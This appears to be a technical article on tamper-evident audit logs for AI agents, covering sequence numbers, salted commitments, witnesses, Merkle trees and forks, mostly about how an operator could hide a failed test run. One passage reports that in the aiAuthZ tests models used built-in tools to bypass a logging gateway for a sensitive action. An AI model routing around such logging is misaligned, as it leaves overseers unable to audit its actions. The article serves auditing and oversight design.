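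A single queue limits how fast actions can be recorded. Zhang's program recorded about 390 to 450 actions a second on a desktop computer, spending most of the time writing to storage. This is enough for many agents, since they spend most of their time waiting for a model. Model calls in *aiAuthZ*'s experiments took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. If each run wrote a record every two seconds, a sequencer that handled 400 records a second could serve about 800 runs at once. A large provider would need several sequencers, each with its own series, or have to number whole batches.

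If someone accidentally starts two sequencers on the same log, both may read 6 as the latest number and issue 7. The storage layer can prevent this. In *writer_log.rs*, agent_store, a storage library for agents, includes the sequence number in the database key, so writing a second record with the same number causes an error.

Emirdag's draft allows two ways to assign sequence numbers. In the first, the operator's software numbers and signs the records, then sends them to an independent custodian. In the second, the custodian numbers each record on receipt and returns the record's digest, which the operator needs for the next record. The second method removes the operator's control over the numbering, but the operator has to wait for the custodian's reply between records and cannot log anything while the connection is down.

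The numbers give the order in which records arrived, whoever assigns them, and this can differ from the order in which events happened. The model call in run C might have happened a few milliseconds before the email in run A, but its record might have reached the sequencer later because of a slow connection. Emirdag's draft queues simultaneous actions in order of arrival and treats the sequence number as authoritative when timestamps are equal. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the recorder tag a group of concurrent actions so that a verifier does not mistake the order of observation for cause and effect.

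An agent can be falsely accused if records reach the sequencer out of order. Suppose the approval service and the mail tool send their records separately, and the approval record is delayed. The email record then gets the lower number, and the agent appears to have sent the email without approval. The harness can prevent this by waiting until the sequencer has confirmed the approval record before it sends the email.

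Runs usually don't have to wait for each other, but a record can identify an earlier record it depends on. If the agent in run C reads a file that run A produced, the harness can put the digest of run A's record in run C's record. Run A's record must then have existed first, regardless of their sequence numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a similar field for delegated tasks, containing the digest of the request in the other agent's log.

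### Lost numbers and void records

Some gaps appear even though no one has tampered with the log. A database counter may issue number 7 to a write that then fails, and many databases do not reuse the number. The next record gets number 8, and there is no record 7. A logger can avoid most of these gaps by assigning the number and storing the record in a single step that either succeeds or fails as a whole, but other runs have to wait during that step.

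A crash can also leave an action unrecorded without creating a gap in the sequence numbers. If the harness sends an email and crashes before it contacts the sequencer, the email has no record and no number. The harness should therefore log the request before it acts and the result afterwards. An interrupted email then appears as a request with no result, and the auditor knows to look for it in the mail gateway's log.

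Emirdag's verification procedure fails any log with a gap in its sequence numbers, so one lost number would make even an untampered log fail permanently. The sequencer can avoid this by writing a void record under the lost number, with the reason and the name of the run that requested the number. The draft doesn't define such a record, but it lets implementers add their own record types.

The company could misuse void records by writing four of them in place of run B, but the pattern of the numbers would give the auditor some reason for suspicion. A harness that waits for confirmation of each record has at most one record in transit, so a crash in run B should lose only one number and end the run. A crash of the sequencer would more likely lose neighbouring numbers. Neither crash explains why 3, 4, 7 and 8 are void while 5 and 6 arrived normally. A series of separate network faults could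 produce the same pattern, so the auditor should ask for other evidence of them, such as server error logs. If the sequencer wrote the void records when the faults occurred, a global digest that an outsider kept from that day will cover them. If the company added them later to replace run B, the log won't match that digest.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating harm by groups of agents, uses gaps in numbering to detect missing records in real time. Each channel through which an agent can act has its own number series, and a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as an arriving record skips a number. The design can then hold an agent's next action until a person signs for it. Investigating a gap the same day is much easier than asking the company a year later why number 7 is void.

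An unbroken series also depends on which events receive numbers. Zhang's program doesn't record actions that it refuses. In one test, it received twenty actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, and logged only the other fifteen. An auditor could not use this log to find out how often an agent tried to email outside addresses. Zhang defends the choice by arguing that an energy budget already limits repeated attempts, and says that operators could choose to record refusals.

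### Restored backups

Restoring a backup can give two records the same number. Suppose the log server fails after record 9 and the latest backup ends at record 6. The restored sequencer continues from 6, so it issues 7, 8 and 9 again. A database rule against duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the restored database contains no records with those numbers. If copies of the old records survive elsewhere, the auditor finds two different continuations of the same first six records.

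A dishonest company could do the same thing on purpose by restoring a backup from before run B and repeating the test until the agent passes. If anyone asks, it could blame a technical failure, and the files alone would not show whether one had occurred.

A safer procedure after a restoration is for the sequencer to retrieve the highest number seen by an outside party before issuing new ones. It then continues above that number and writes a record that lists the lost range. In the example, it would resume at 10 and record that 7 to 9 are lost. This doesn't recover the lost records, and the auditor may still doubt the explanation, but no number refers to two different records and the company has had to declare the loss.

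### Opening and closing records

A run's first numbered record should exist before anyone knows how the run will turn out, so the harness can request an opening record from the sequencer before the first model call. This record would contain the run's name, the task, and the agent and model versions. If each run also has a closing record, the three runs leave eighteen records instead of twelve.

Opening records make run B harder to hide if an outsider receives them promptly, because the outsider then knows that the run exists before the company learns that the agent has failed.

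The company can also log a plan before the test, for example "three runs of the sales forecast task". A run missing from the end of the series is then a departure from the plan. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* similarly suggests that registering an experiment's plan in advance would make selective reporting harder, though not impossible.

### Runs outside the sequence

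Global sequence numbers cannot reveal a run that never reaches the sequencer. If an engineer carries out run B on a laptop with a separate copy of the harness, the records from runs A and C get numbers 1 to 8. The series has no gaps, the global chain verifies, and an outside party's count of eight records is correct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves, within an explicit model, that an audit cannot support a claim about every action unless an independent record covers those actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly state that their recorder does not try to provide completeness.

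An agent can also act outside the numbered log without anyone intending it. *aiAuthZ* describes tests with two agent harnesses that kept their built-in tools for running commands and reaching the web, alongside a gateway that logged every decision. The models used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. One remedy *aiAuthZ* offers is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway. If the email account's password is only there, the agent cannot send from that account without a logged call. This constrains the agent much more than the company, which can open another account.

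The operator also decides how much one series covers. In Emirdag's draft, each agent has its own chain, there is no order between chains, and the operator assigns the agents' identifiers. If the company ran test B under a second identifier, the first agent's chain would have no gap. The auditor therefore needs a list of all the agents, ideally from the custodian that holds the chains, but even that list would omit an agent the company never registered.

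Sardianos and colleagues propose that before the system starts, the operator should publish a sealed statement of the channels it records and the ones it knows it does not. An investigator can later distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody promised to collect. For the email agent, the statement might read "all runs of this agent on the company's test servers, but not on developers' laptops". A buyer could then decide whether a claim about the test servers is good enough.

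### What the numbers reveal about activity

If one number series covers all of a company's runs, anyone who sees part of it can tell how busy the company is. A customer who receives the log of run A learns that at least nine records existed when the run ended, and that at least five of them came from other runs. If one of the customer's runs ends at number 48,210 on a Monday and another ends at 61,730 a week later, the customer can work out that the company's agents produced 13,520 records in between. Emirdag's draft warns that the number, time and agent identifier in each header reveal how often and when an agent acts, even to someone who cannot read any payloads.

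A well-known statistical method can estimate the total from a few numbers. During the Second World War, Allied analysts used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was producing. If *k* is the number of items seen and *m* is the highest serial number among them, the estimate of the total is *m*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1. For run A, *k* is 4 and *m* is 9:

```
9 × (1 + 1/4) − 1 = 10.25
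```

The true total is 12. Five of the numbers below 9 are unseen, an average of 1.25 before each seen number. The estimate assumes that about 1.25 unseen numbers also lie above the highest seen one.

The method requires a random sample, but the numbers in one run cluster around the time of the run. The same formula gives 9 for run B because it ended early, and 14 for run C because it ended last. If the company produced another ten thousand records after run A, the estimate from run A's log would still be 10.25. An outsider can rely on the highest number as a minimum for the total, and on the difference between two numbers as the amount of activity between them, but estimates of the total are less reliable.

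The company can't hide the numbers from an auditor, who needs them to discover that run B is missing. It can limit who else sees them, and Emirdag recommends controlling access to this information as strictly as to the payloads. It can also keep a separate series for each customer, so that nobody can count the work done for others, but then each series covers less and the company has more places to put an unwanted run. Starting the series at a random number hides the total, though differences between numbers still show activity. If the company does this, an outside party should store the starting number before the first run. Otherwise the company could delete the earliest runs and claim that the series began later.

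## How salted commitments hide content that plain hashes reveal

An auditor needs all twelve envelopes to check the numbering, and each envelope contains `c_i`, the digest of the record's payload. If `c_i` is a plain hash, withholding the payload may not keep it private. The score in run B is either "pass" or "fail", so an auditor can hash both words and see which digest matches the one in record 8's envelope. The same method works for an access decision that is always "allow" or "deny", and for Inspect's approval records, which have only five possible decisions to try.

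Tool calls take longer to guess. Suppose the harness hashes the tool's name together with the recipient's address. If the agent has 20 tools and the guesser has a list of 50,000 addresses, there are 1,000,000 candidates. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48.2 microseconds to serialize, hash and chain one event, using Python on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. At that rate, a million guesses take about 48 seconds, and a guesser could finish sooner by skipping the chaining and using faster software. If the payload also names one of 100 possible attachments, there are 100 million candidates, which take about 80 minutes at the same rate.

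The guesser can also compute the hashes in advance. Low Entropy's *Everything you need to know about selective disclosure*, a blog post about digital identity cards, describes tables that list the digest of every likely value of a field. A table built for one log format can be used on any log in that format. Someone who already suspects that the agent wrote to j.moss@outside.example needs to compute only one hash for each tool to confirm it.

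### Information that does not stop a guesser

Encrypting the payload does not prevent guessing if its plain digest stays visible. Anyone who can see the digest can hash a guess at the original text and compare the two hashes without decrypting anything.

Hashing extra information with the payload helps only if the guesser doesn't know that information. The record digest `h_i` also covers the run name, the two sequence numbers and the previous digest, but these are all in the envelope, so the guesser can copy them. A timestamp adds little protection. If the payload contains the time to the millisecond and the guesser knows it to within a second, each candidate has 1,000 variants. Testing a million candidates would then take a billion hashes, or about 13 hours with the slow program.

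A tool's result sometimes contains an unpredictable value, such as a random message identifier from the mail server, which protects the payload. But the company shouldn't rely on this, because the email's recipient may also have the identifier.

Some proposed formats for agent records contain digests that a reader could test by hashing guesses. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines an optional field that is the SHA-256 hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. The field has no salt because two policy engines have to compute the same value for the same action. Someone who knows the agent, the permissions and the time can therefore test each type of action. Another optional field contains a plain hash of a tool's input or output, along with its size in bytes, which a reader can use to rule out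 many wrong guesses before hashing anything. This field can also include the first 256 characters of the data, although the draft forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a planned system that checks an agent's tool calls against signed permissions. The system's log replaces sensitive arguments with "hash commitments", which Racioppi presents as a way to hold less personal data, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The description of the log does not specify a salt. Without one, anyone with a list of addresses could find out which ones the log contains.

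### Hiding and binding

A commitment lets the company fix a value now and reveal it later. It is hiding if someone who has only the commitment cannot learn the value, and binding if the company cannot later reveal a different value that passes the check.

A plain hash is binding, because a second value with the same digest would be a collision, but it does not hide a value that people can guess. Encryption alone can hide a value without being binding. For example, a one-time pad combines each letter of the message with a random letter of the key, so the same ciphertext decrypts to "fail" under one key and "pass" under another. The company could wait until the audit to decide which key to hand over. Someone who chooses both keys can construct such a ciphertext even for AES-GCM, a widely used cipher.

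A salted hash is both hiding and binding:

```
c = H(salt ‖ encoded value)
```

The salt is a random string of at least 128 bits, and each commitment gets a new one. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible 128-bit salts. To rule out a single candidate value, a guesser would have to try them all, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion hashes a second. (Preimage resistance alone does not guarantee that a digest leaks nothing about its input. Proofs of hiding usually treat the hash function as if it were completely random.)

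Binding does not depend on the salt being random. If the company uses poor salts, it exposes its own data but still cannot change the committed values, so the auditor doesn't need to check how the company generated the salts.

### Committing to the recipient in run B

The email record in run B has four fields: the tool, the recipient, the attachment and the result. The harness makes a separate commitment to each. For the recipient, it does the following:

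1. It draws a 128-bit salt from a cryptographically secure random number generator.
2. It encodes the field's name and value, and hashes them with the salt.
3. It puts the commitment in the record and stores the salt and value in a private database.

With invented, shortened digits, the result looks like this:

```
salt:        8c41…e09d
value:       ["to", "j.moss@outside.example"]
commitment:  H(salt ‖ value) = b3f8
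```

The `c_i` in the envelope is the hash of the four field commitments. When the auditor asks for the recipient, the company sends the opening (the salt and the value) and the other three commitments. The auditor hashes the opening and gets b3f8, then hashes all four commitments and gets `c_i`. The checks on the envelope and the chain are the same as before. The auditor learns who received the email but not the attachment's name.

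To show the finance team's address instead, the company would need a salt that, when hashed with that address, also gives b3f8. The two salt-and-address pairs would then be a hash collision.

The hash should cover the field's name as well as its value. Farley includes the name to stop anyone from substituting one field for another. Without the name, if the record also had a commitment to the sender's address, the company could open that commitment and present the address as the recipient's.

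As with any fields joined for hashing, the verifier also has to know where the salt ends and the value begins. A fixed salt length settles this, and so does Farley's main method, which puts the salt, name and value in separate fields of a JSON object. But for software that publishes a separate commitment for each field, the draft specifies SHA-256(salt ‖ value), with a salt of at least 16 bytes and no maximum length. A commitment to the number 150 with a 16-byte salt can then also be opened as 50, by moving the character "1" to the end of the salt to make it 17 bytes. A verifier should therefore accept only one salt length.

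### Secret salts and password salts

Websites also salt the passwords they store, but they can keep the salts openly beside the hashes. The salts give users with the same password different hashes, so an attacker cannot use one prepared table against all accounts. An attacker who steals the database can still guess passwords one account at a time, so the website relies on hard-to-guess passwords and a deliberately slow hash function.

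A public salt would do little to hide a log's contents, because many fields have few possible values. If the salt for run B's score were in the envelope, a guesser would still need only two hashes to find the score. The salt therefore has to stay secret until the company opens the commitment. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard for revealing parts of a signed document, forbids anyone who withholds a field from revealing its salt.

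The salt also has to be unpredictable. If the harness used the time in seconds as the salt, there would be only 86,400 possible salts in a day. Testing both scores with each salt would take 172,800 hashes, or about eight seconds with the slow Python program.

### A separate salt for each field

If the four fields of the email record shared one salt, opening the tool's name would also reveal the recipient's salt. A reader could then test 50,000 addresses in about 2.4 seconds. Fett and colleagues require a different salt for each field that the holder may want to withhold.

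Reusing a salt in different records reveals which values are equal. If the harness used the same salt for the recipient in all three runs, anyone with the envelopes could see from the commitments that runs A and C had the same recipient and run B had a different one. Plain hashes have the same problem, and the frequency of each digest can then identify its value. If 95% of approval records share one digest, it is probably the digest of "approve".

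Separate fields also let the company answer a narrow question without revealing the underlying data. Low Entropy explains that identity cards can have an "over 21" field, so that a shop doesn't need the customer's date of birth. The harness could add a yes-or-no field for whether an email's recipient is outside the company. The auditor could then check a ban on outside email by opening only that field. Every email record would need the field, because if only outside emails had it, its presence would reveal the answer. Since the harness fills in the field itself, the auditor should also ask the company to open some of the addresses to check the field's accuracy.

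### SD-JWT and a draft for agent records

Fett and colleagues' SD-JWT standard is useful for identity documents. An issuer, such as a government office, signs a document in which digests replace some of the fields. The holder receives the document with all the openings and passes on only those that a particular shop or website needs. The signature remains valid when the holder leaves some out, because it covers the digests.

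Each opening is a list of the salt, the field's name and its value. One of the standard's examples is:

```
["_26bc4LT-ac6q2KI6cBW5es", "family_name", "Möbius"]
```

The issuer encodes this list as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, then hashes the string, by default with SHA-256. The holder later sends the same string, so the verifier hashes exactly what the issuer hashed. The verifier therefore needs no rules about spacing or accented letters, which avoids one cause of false alarms. The issuer has to hide the original order of the fields, for example by sorting the digests.

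*Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), a draft, adapts this method to signed records of agent actions, using 128-bit salts. In one of its scenarios, a company wants to prove that a control blocked an action without revealing which operator started it. In another, a regulator receives every field of a record and an auditing partner receives only the outcome. Both have the same signed record with the same identifier, because the identifier covers the commitments and not the opened values.

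The draft lets a company hide certain fields, including the operator, the agent's version, the type of effect and the individual policy checks. The time, the type of action, the decision, a flag showing whether a person made the decision, the status of the effect and the links to other records must stay readable. Verifiers must reject a record that hides any of these. This division is sensible for audits because the company can keep its customers' identities private but cannot hide that it allowed an action.

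However, digests of the request and the response must also stay visible, because the verifier needs them to check that a reported effect matches the evidence. If these digests are plain hashes, someone can test likely requests against them even if the other fields are hidden.

Mih also writes that salts make commitments unlinkable across verifiers, which is true of separate records with separate salts. But two people who receive the same record see the same commitments and identifier, so they can match their copies. Low Entropy describes this as the most serious weakness of salted hashes for identity cards, because two websites could combine what they know about a visitor. Being able to match copies is mostly an advantage in an audit log, since two auditors can check that the company gave them the same record.

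The signature is weaker evidence in an agent log than on an identity card, because the company signs its own records, whereas a government office normally has no reason to help someone lie about their age.

### Decoys and missing fields

The number of commitments can reveal information even if nobody opens them. If a record has one commitment for each recipient, a count of 400 shows that it was a mass mailing. SD-JWT therefore allows decoys, which are digests of random data that don't correspond to any field. Mih recommends including at least one decoy in every list of hidden fields and choosing the number of decoys so that nobody can work it out from the number of real fields. An issuer can also use decoys to pad every list to the same length.

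Decoys make it harder for an auditor who distrusts the company to detect hidden recipients. Suppose the agent in run B had written to both the finance team and J. Moss. The company could open the commitment to the finance team's address and leave the one to Moss's unopened. Under Mih's rules, a verifier treats an unopened digest as a decoy and must not report it as an error, so the auditor would see an ordinary email to the finance team. Mih does require verifiers to report how many policy checks remain hidden and whether any compulsory fields are missing. A log of emails would need a similar warning for recipients.

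The harness could avoid the problem by using decoys that the company can open. Each email record could have ten places for recipients, with a salted commitment to the word "empty" in every unused place. An outsider could not tell the empty places from the others, but an auditor could ask the company to open all ten. Mih's decoys do not allow this, because the software does not keep the random data it used to make them.

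The run names, sequence numbers and names of the compulsory fields remain visible even with salted commitments. If the company hands over encrypted payloads, the recipient can also tell a short message from a long report by its length, unless the harness pads the payloads.

### Storing or deriving the secrets

The company has to be able to open a commitment months or years later, and there are several ways to keep the necessary secrets.

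| Method | What the company must keep | What it reveals to open one value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random salts | a salt for every field | that field's salt | losing salts |
| Salts derived from a master key | one key | that field's salt | a leaked key exposes every field to guessing |
| Keyed hash with one key | one key | the key | the auditor can test guesses on every other field |
| A separate encryption key for each record | a master secret and the encrypted payloads | that record's key | a plain digest may still reveal the payload |

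With all four methods, the company also has to keep the values it may want to open. Random salts are the simplest choice, and four 16-byte salts add only 64 bytes to each record, or 64 MB for a million records. Farley recommends a fresh random salt for every field of every receipt, and Mih requires companies to keep the salts for as long as they may need to open the record.

A company that does not want to store millions of salts can calculate them from a master key:

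```
salt = HMAC_k(global number ‖ field name)
```

Revealing one salt does not reveal the key or the other salts, but the inputs must be different for every commitment. If the company restores a backup and issues number 7 twice, both records get the same salts, so an outsider can see which fields match.

A keyed hash of the value, `HMAC_k(value)`, needs no salt. Equal values have equal digests, so company staff who have the key can find every record with a certain address by searching for one digest. But equal digests also reveal which records share a value. To prove a value to an auditor, the company has to hand over the key, and the auditor can then test guesses against the whole log.

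The fourth method is the one in Bindschaedler and colleagues' *Agent Flight Recorder*. The recorder derives a key for each epoch, or batch of records, from a master secret, and then derives a key for each event from the epoch's key:

```
K_t     = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)
k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)
```

HKDF is a standard function that derives keys from a secret. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot calculate the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains an epoch's key, for instance by subpoena, can decrypt every event in that epoch. An event key also decrypts the whole payload, so the company cannot disclose an email's recipient without disclosing the rest of the event.

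### The Agent Flight Recorder's payload hash

Each record in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design contains the tool's name and the time in readable form. It also contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, and the paper mentions no salt, so anyone who guesses the whole payload correctly can confirm the guess without the decryption key. The paper's claim that an auditor can check a record's authenticity in a way that "reveals nothing about the event's content" is therefore too strong.

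How easily someone can guess a payload from its plain hash depends on the event. The payload can include the policy result, the approver, the exact command and its effects, and the guesser has to get all of them right. A web search that returned a long page would be practically impossible to guess, but a refused call with no output would be much easier, especially for a business partner who already knew most of the details and only wanted to find out who had refused it.

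The recorder could easily fix this by adding a 128-bit random salt to each payload before hashing and encrypting it. An auditor who receives the event's key would decrypt the salt along with the rest of the payload, and no one else could test guesses against the hash.

### Commitments that the company does not open

The company can refuse to open the recipient field of run B, and the auditor has no cryptographic way to force it to. The auditor should then treat the recipient as unknown, so the claim that the agent wrote only to the finance team remains unproven. A contract between the company and its customer could also count a refusal as a violation.

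Losing the salt has the same effect as refusing to open the commitment. Even if the company still knows the address, it can no longer prove that b3f8 commits to it. A claim that the salt was lost is also hard to disprove, and it could conceal that the harness wrote random digits instead of a real commitment. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the company to open a few commitments soon after each run, when it has little excuse for having lost a salt.

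If the company chooses which fields to open, it can show the auditor the recipients in runs A and C and keep the one in run B closed. It is better for the auditor to choose, after the company has given the commitments to an outsider. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, use this order to check companies that train language models for clients. The training company first commits to a record of every training step, with a new 256-bit salt for each, and only then does a random draw decide which steps the auditor will check. The probability of finding at least one bad record is

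```
P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)
```

where `N` is the number of records, `k` the number of bad ones, `s` the number the auditor checks, and `C(n, s)` the number of ways to choose `s` items from `n`. For 200 records and a sample of ten, Xia and colleagues calculate a probability of 5% if one record is bad, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are.

The same formula applies to emails. If five of 200 emails went to outside addresses, an auditor who opened ten recipients at random would probably miss all five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to open 90. If each email also has a yes-or-no field for outside recipients, the company can open that field for all 200 without revealing any addresses. The auditor can then use the random sample to check that the yes-or-no answers agree with the addresses.

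### Deleting personal data

J. Moss might ask the company to delete their address. Removing the whole record would leave a gap in the numbering. Deleting only the payload is not enough if the log contains its plain digest, because anyone who has the address can still check it against the digest. With a salted commitment, the company can delete the address and its salt and leave b3f8 in the record. The chain still verifies, and nobody can check the address against b3f8 without the salt. The company must therefore delete every copy of the salt, including those in backups, and any auditor who received the opening must delete it too.

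If the company derived a salt from a master key, deleting the salt achieves nothing while the key exists, because the company can calculate the salt again. Farley allows software to derive each person's salts from a separate secret, as long as erasing one person's secret cannot affect commitments about anyone else. The company could then delete the secret for J. Moss and keep the others.

The *Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar difficulty. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event's key is not enough, because the epoch's key can be used to regenerate it, so the company has to destroy or replace the key material for the epoch. By their formula, though, the master secret can also be used to regenerate the epoch's key, so the company would have to destroy the master secret too, after giving the other epochs new keys that don't depend on it. Even then, the log would still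 contain the unsalted payload hash, and someone could test guesses against it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining metadata reveals and the retention policy.

Deleting salts also lets the company destroy evidence. It could delete the salt for run B's recipient and claim it was honoring a privacy request. If the company had to log each deletion with its date and reason, but without the person's name, the auditor would at least know when it happened. Audit rules could also require the company to keep all salts until the audit ends, as far as the law allows.

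### False values in valid commitments

A valid opening proves that the harness committed to this value, but the value may have been false from the start. Xia and colleagues make this point about training records, so their auditor repeats the selected training steps and compares the results with the records. An auditor cannot repeat an email the agent has already sent, so checking the opened address in run B still requires an independent record, such as the mail gateway's delivery log.

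## What parties outside the operator must hold or record

Sequence numbers, hash chains and commitments constrain the company only if someone outside it holds a value from before a change. The smallest useful value is a checkpoint, which consists of the number of records in the log, the newest global digest (the head) and the time. The outside party that stores checkpoints is the witness. After record 9 of the email test, the sequencer might send the witness this:

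```
log:      email-agent-tests
time:     14:20:00
records:  9
head:     a71c
```

The witness doesn't need the payloads or even the envelopes. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses, has them sign the time, the log's name, the number of records and one digest. Its example for a log of 20,852,163 records is five short lines long.

Suppose the company removes run B and renumbers the rest. The log now has eight records, but the witness knows there were at least nine. If the company adds invented records to restore the count, the auditor recomputes the global digest of record 9 from the envelopes and gets a value other than a71c. If the company instead removes records 10 to 12, the log passes the check because the first nine records and their digests stay the same.

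### The exposed interval

The company can still delete or rewrite any record newer than the latest checkpoint. If the witness receives a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, the company has until 15:00 to delete a run that started at 14:25 and failed at 14:40. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the length of this interval by multiplying the number of records between checkpoints by the average time between records. At one record a second, a checkpoint every 100 records gives an interval of 100 seconds. But agents produce records in bursts, so if the sequencer sends a checkpoint only after every 100 records, the last few records of an evening may stay exposed until morning. The sequencer should therefore also send checkpoints at fixed times.

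An operator can also delay checkpoints on purpose, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that somebody has to watch for this. The witness can detect delays if the operator has agreed to send a checkpoint every ten minutes, even when there are no new records. The operator could still blame a network fault for a missing checkpoint, but the witness would know which time to ask about.

The company can better protect individual runs by also sending a checkpoint for each run's opening record. This prevents it from removing a whole run, though it can still cut off the end of one.

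A checkpoint gives only the latest time the records could have been written. The nine records existed by 14:20, but the company might have prepared them a month earlier. To rule out such early preparation, the witness can send a random number that the next record must include. That record and every later one in the chain depend on the number, so the company must have assembled them after receiving it. It could still have copied payloads from an old run.

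### What a checkpoint discloses

Like the sequence numbers, the count and the time reveal how busy the company is. If the company sends a checkpoint at the start of every run, the witness also learns how many runs there are and when each begins. This may be acceptable if the witness is bound by contract, but less so if competitors can read the checkpoints because they are public.

The company could instead send the witness a salted commitment to the count and head, and open it at the audit. The witness would learn only that a checkpoint exists, so the auditor would have to check later that the count never falls and that each head extends the one before. The witness should also tell the auditor how many commitments it received, or the company could open only the convenient ones.

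Checkpoints can't restore lost records. If the company deletes the whole log, the witness can prove that it held nine records but not what they contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that payloads need a separate storage arrangement. A witness with a copy of every envelope would at least preserve the list of runs, but it would also see which runs took place and when.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

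With a hash chain, a witness that holds the head at record 9 and receives a new one at record 12 has to process records 10 to 12 to check that the second head extends the first. The work grows with the number of records, so a gap of several million takes a lot of it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their prototype, which uses a version of the Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

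In a Merkle tree like the one in Zhang's program, the single digest left after hashing in pairs is the root. Here is a tree over the first eight records of the email test, where `T(3-4)` is the digest that covers records 3 and 4:

```
                     T(1-8)
             /                  \
         T(1-4)                T(5-8)
        /      \              /      \
    T(1-2)    T(3-4)      T(5-6)    T(7-8)
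    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
  T(1) T(2) T(3) T(4)   T(5) T(6) T(7) T(8)
```

Changing any record changes every digest above it, up to the root, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. A checkpoint can therefore contain the root instead of the chain's head.

An inclusion proof shows that a certain record is in the tree. Suppose the auditor has the envelope of record 7, the email in run B, and the witness holds `T(1-8)`. The company supplies `T(8)`, `T(5-6)` and `T(1-4)`, and the auditor computes:

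```
T(7)   = hash of record 7's envelope
T(7-8) = H(T(7) ‖ T(8))
T(5-8) = H(T(5-6) ‖ T(7-8))
T(1-8) = H(T(1-4) ‖ T(5-8))
```

If the last value matches the witness's root, record 7 was in the log when the witness received the checkpoint. The order in which the digests are joined also fixes the record's position, so an auditor can ask for record 7 by its number alone, and the company must either produce the original record or admit that it can't. The proof contains one digest per level of the tree, so a proof for a log of 80 million records contains 27 digests.

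A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the witness already has a root from when the log had six records. That root is `H(T(1-4) ‖ T(5-6))`, because the last two records did not yet have a pair beside them. The company now sends `T(1-4)`, `T(5-6)` and `T(7-8)`. The witness makes two calculations:

```
old root = H(T(1-4) ‖ T(5-6))
new root = H(T(1-4) ‖ H(T(5-6) ‖ T(7-8)))
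```

If both results match, the two logs have the same first six records, and the witness has seen none of them. If the company had removed records 3 and 4 in the meantime, `T(1-4)` would be different, and only a hash collision could make the old root fit. After this check the witness can discard the old root, since the new one also covers the first six records. (Crosby and Wallach call the two kinds of proof membership and incremental proofs. The names used here are those in IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force.)

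The tree should hash records and pairs of digests with different prefixes. Otherwise, if a record could have the same form as two digests joined together, the company could pass off the pair `T(3) ‖ T(4)` as a single record. Trees can also be ambiguous when the number of records is not a power of two. Bindschaedler and colleagues' software duplicates the last digest in that case, so three records have the same root as those three followed by a copy of the third. The sequence numbers inside the records would reveal the copy, and so would a record count in the checkpoint.

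A consistency proof doesn't show which runs the new records belong to, so the auditor still needs all the envelopes.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of such trees is in web security. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm which public key belongs to which website, and a careless or dishonest authority could issue a false certificate without the website's owner finding out. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs that anyone can monitor. A log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and according to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. Failure to supply one is evidence that the log has misbehaved. Visitors to the website don't have to wait for this check, because it can be done afterwards.

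An agent log could use the same kind of promise. If a customer orders run B, the sequencer could send the customer a signed receipt for the run's opening record. The company would later have to show that the record is in the log, or explain why it signed a receipt for a record it can't show.

Two other features of Certificate Transparency are harder to copy for agent logs. First, certificates are public, so a website's owner can search for false ones in its name, but nobody outside the company would recognize that a test run was missing. Second, browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without the required timestamps, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. An email from an unlogged agent run still reaches its recipient unless the mail gateway refuses to send it.

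### Forks

A company can also keep two valid logs. Suppose it shows a regulator the real twelve records and shows a buyer a version in which run B writes to the finance team and passes. The two histories form a fork, sharing records 1 and 2 and differing from record 3 on. Each version has twelve records, correct links and a valid head, so neither the regulator nor the buyer can detect the fork alone.

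If the two auditors compare heads, they find that the same log has two different heads at record 12. If the company signed both, the signatures are evidence that anyone can check. Heads from different times, say records 9 and 12, would differ even in an honest log, so the auditors would have to ask the company for a consistency proof between the two heads. An earlier draft of the Certificate Transparency standard, by Laurie, relies on the same comparison of roots and consistency proofs to detect a log that shows different things to different people.

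The company can never merge the two histories, because no later head can extend both. It has to keep track of which auditor has seen which version and prevent the auditors from comparing heads for as long as the log matters.

Crosby and Wallach therefore require anyone who receives a head from the logger to pass it on to auditors immediately, for example by a gossip protocol, in which the parties exchange the heads they have seen. At least one auditor must check each head. If the logger can predict that nobody will check a head, the logger can tamper with the records it covers without being caught. On the web, hardly anyone had deployed gossip by 2020, partly because most proposals required changes to internet infrastructure. An email agent's auditors may not know of each other, so they may be unable to exchange heads directly.

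Auditors who share a witness don't need to gossip. Under *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature means that the root belongs to the largest consistent log the witness has seen under that name. An honest witness that has signed the regulator's version will not sign the buyer's, because the company can't supply a consistency proof between them. If both auditors require this witness's signature, the company can't get them to accept conflicting versions. If they rely on different witnesses, the company can give each witness a different version.

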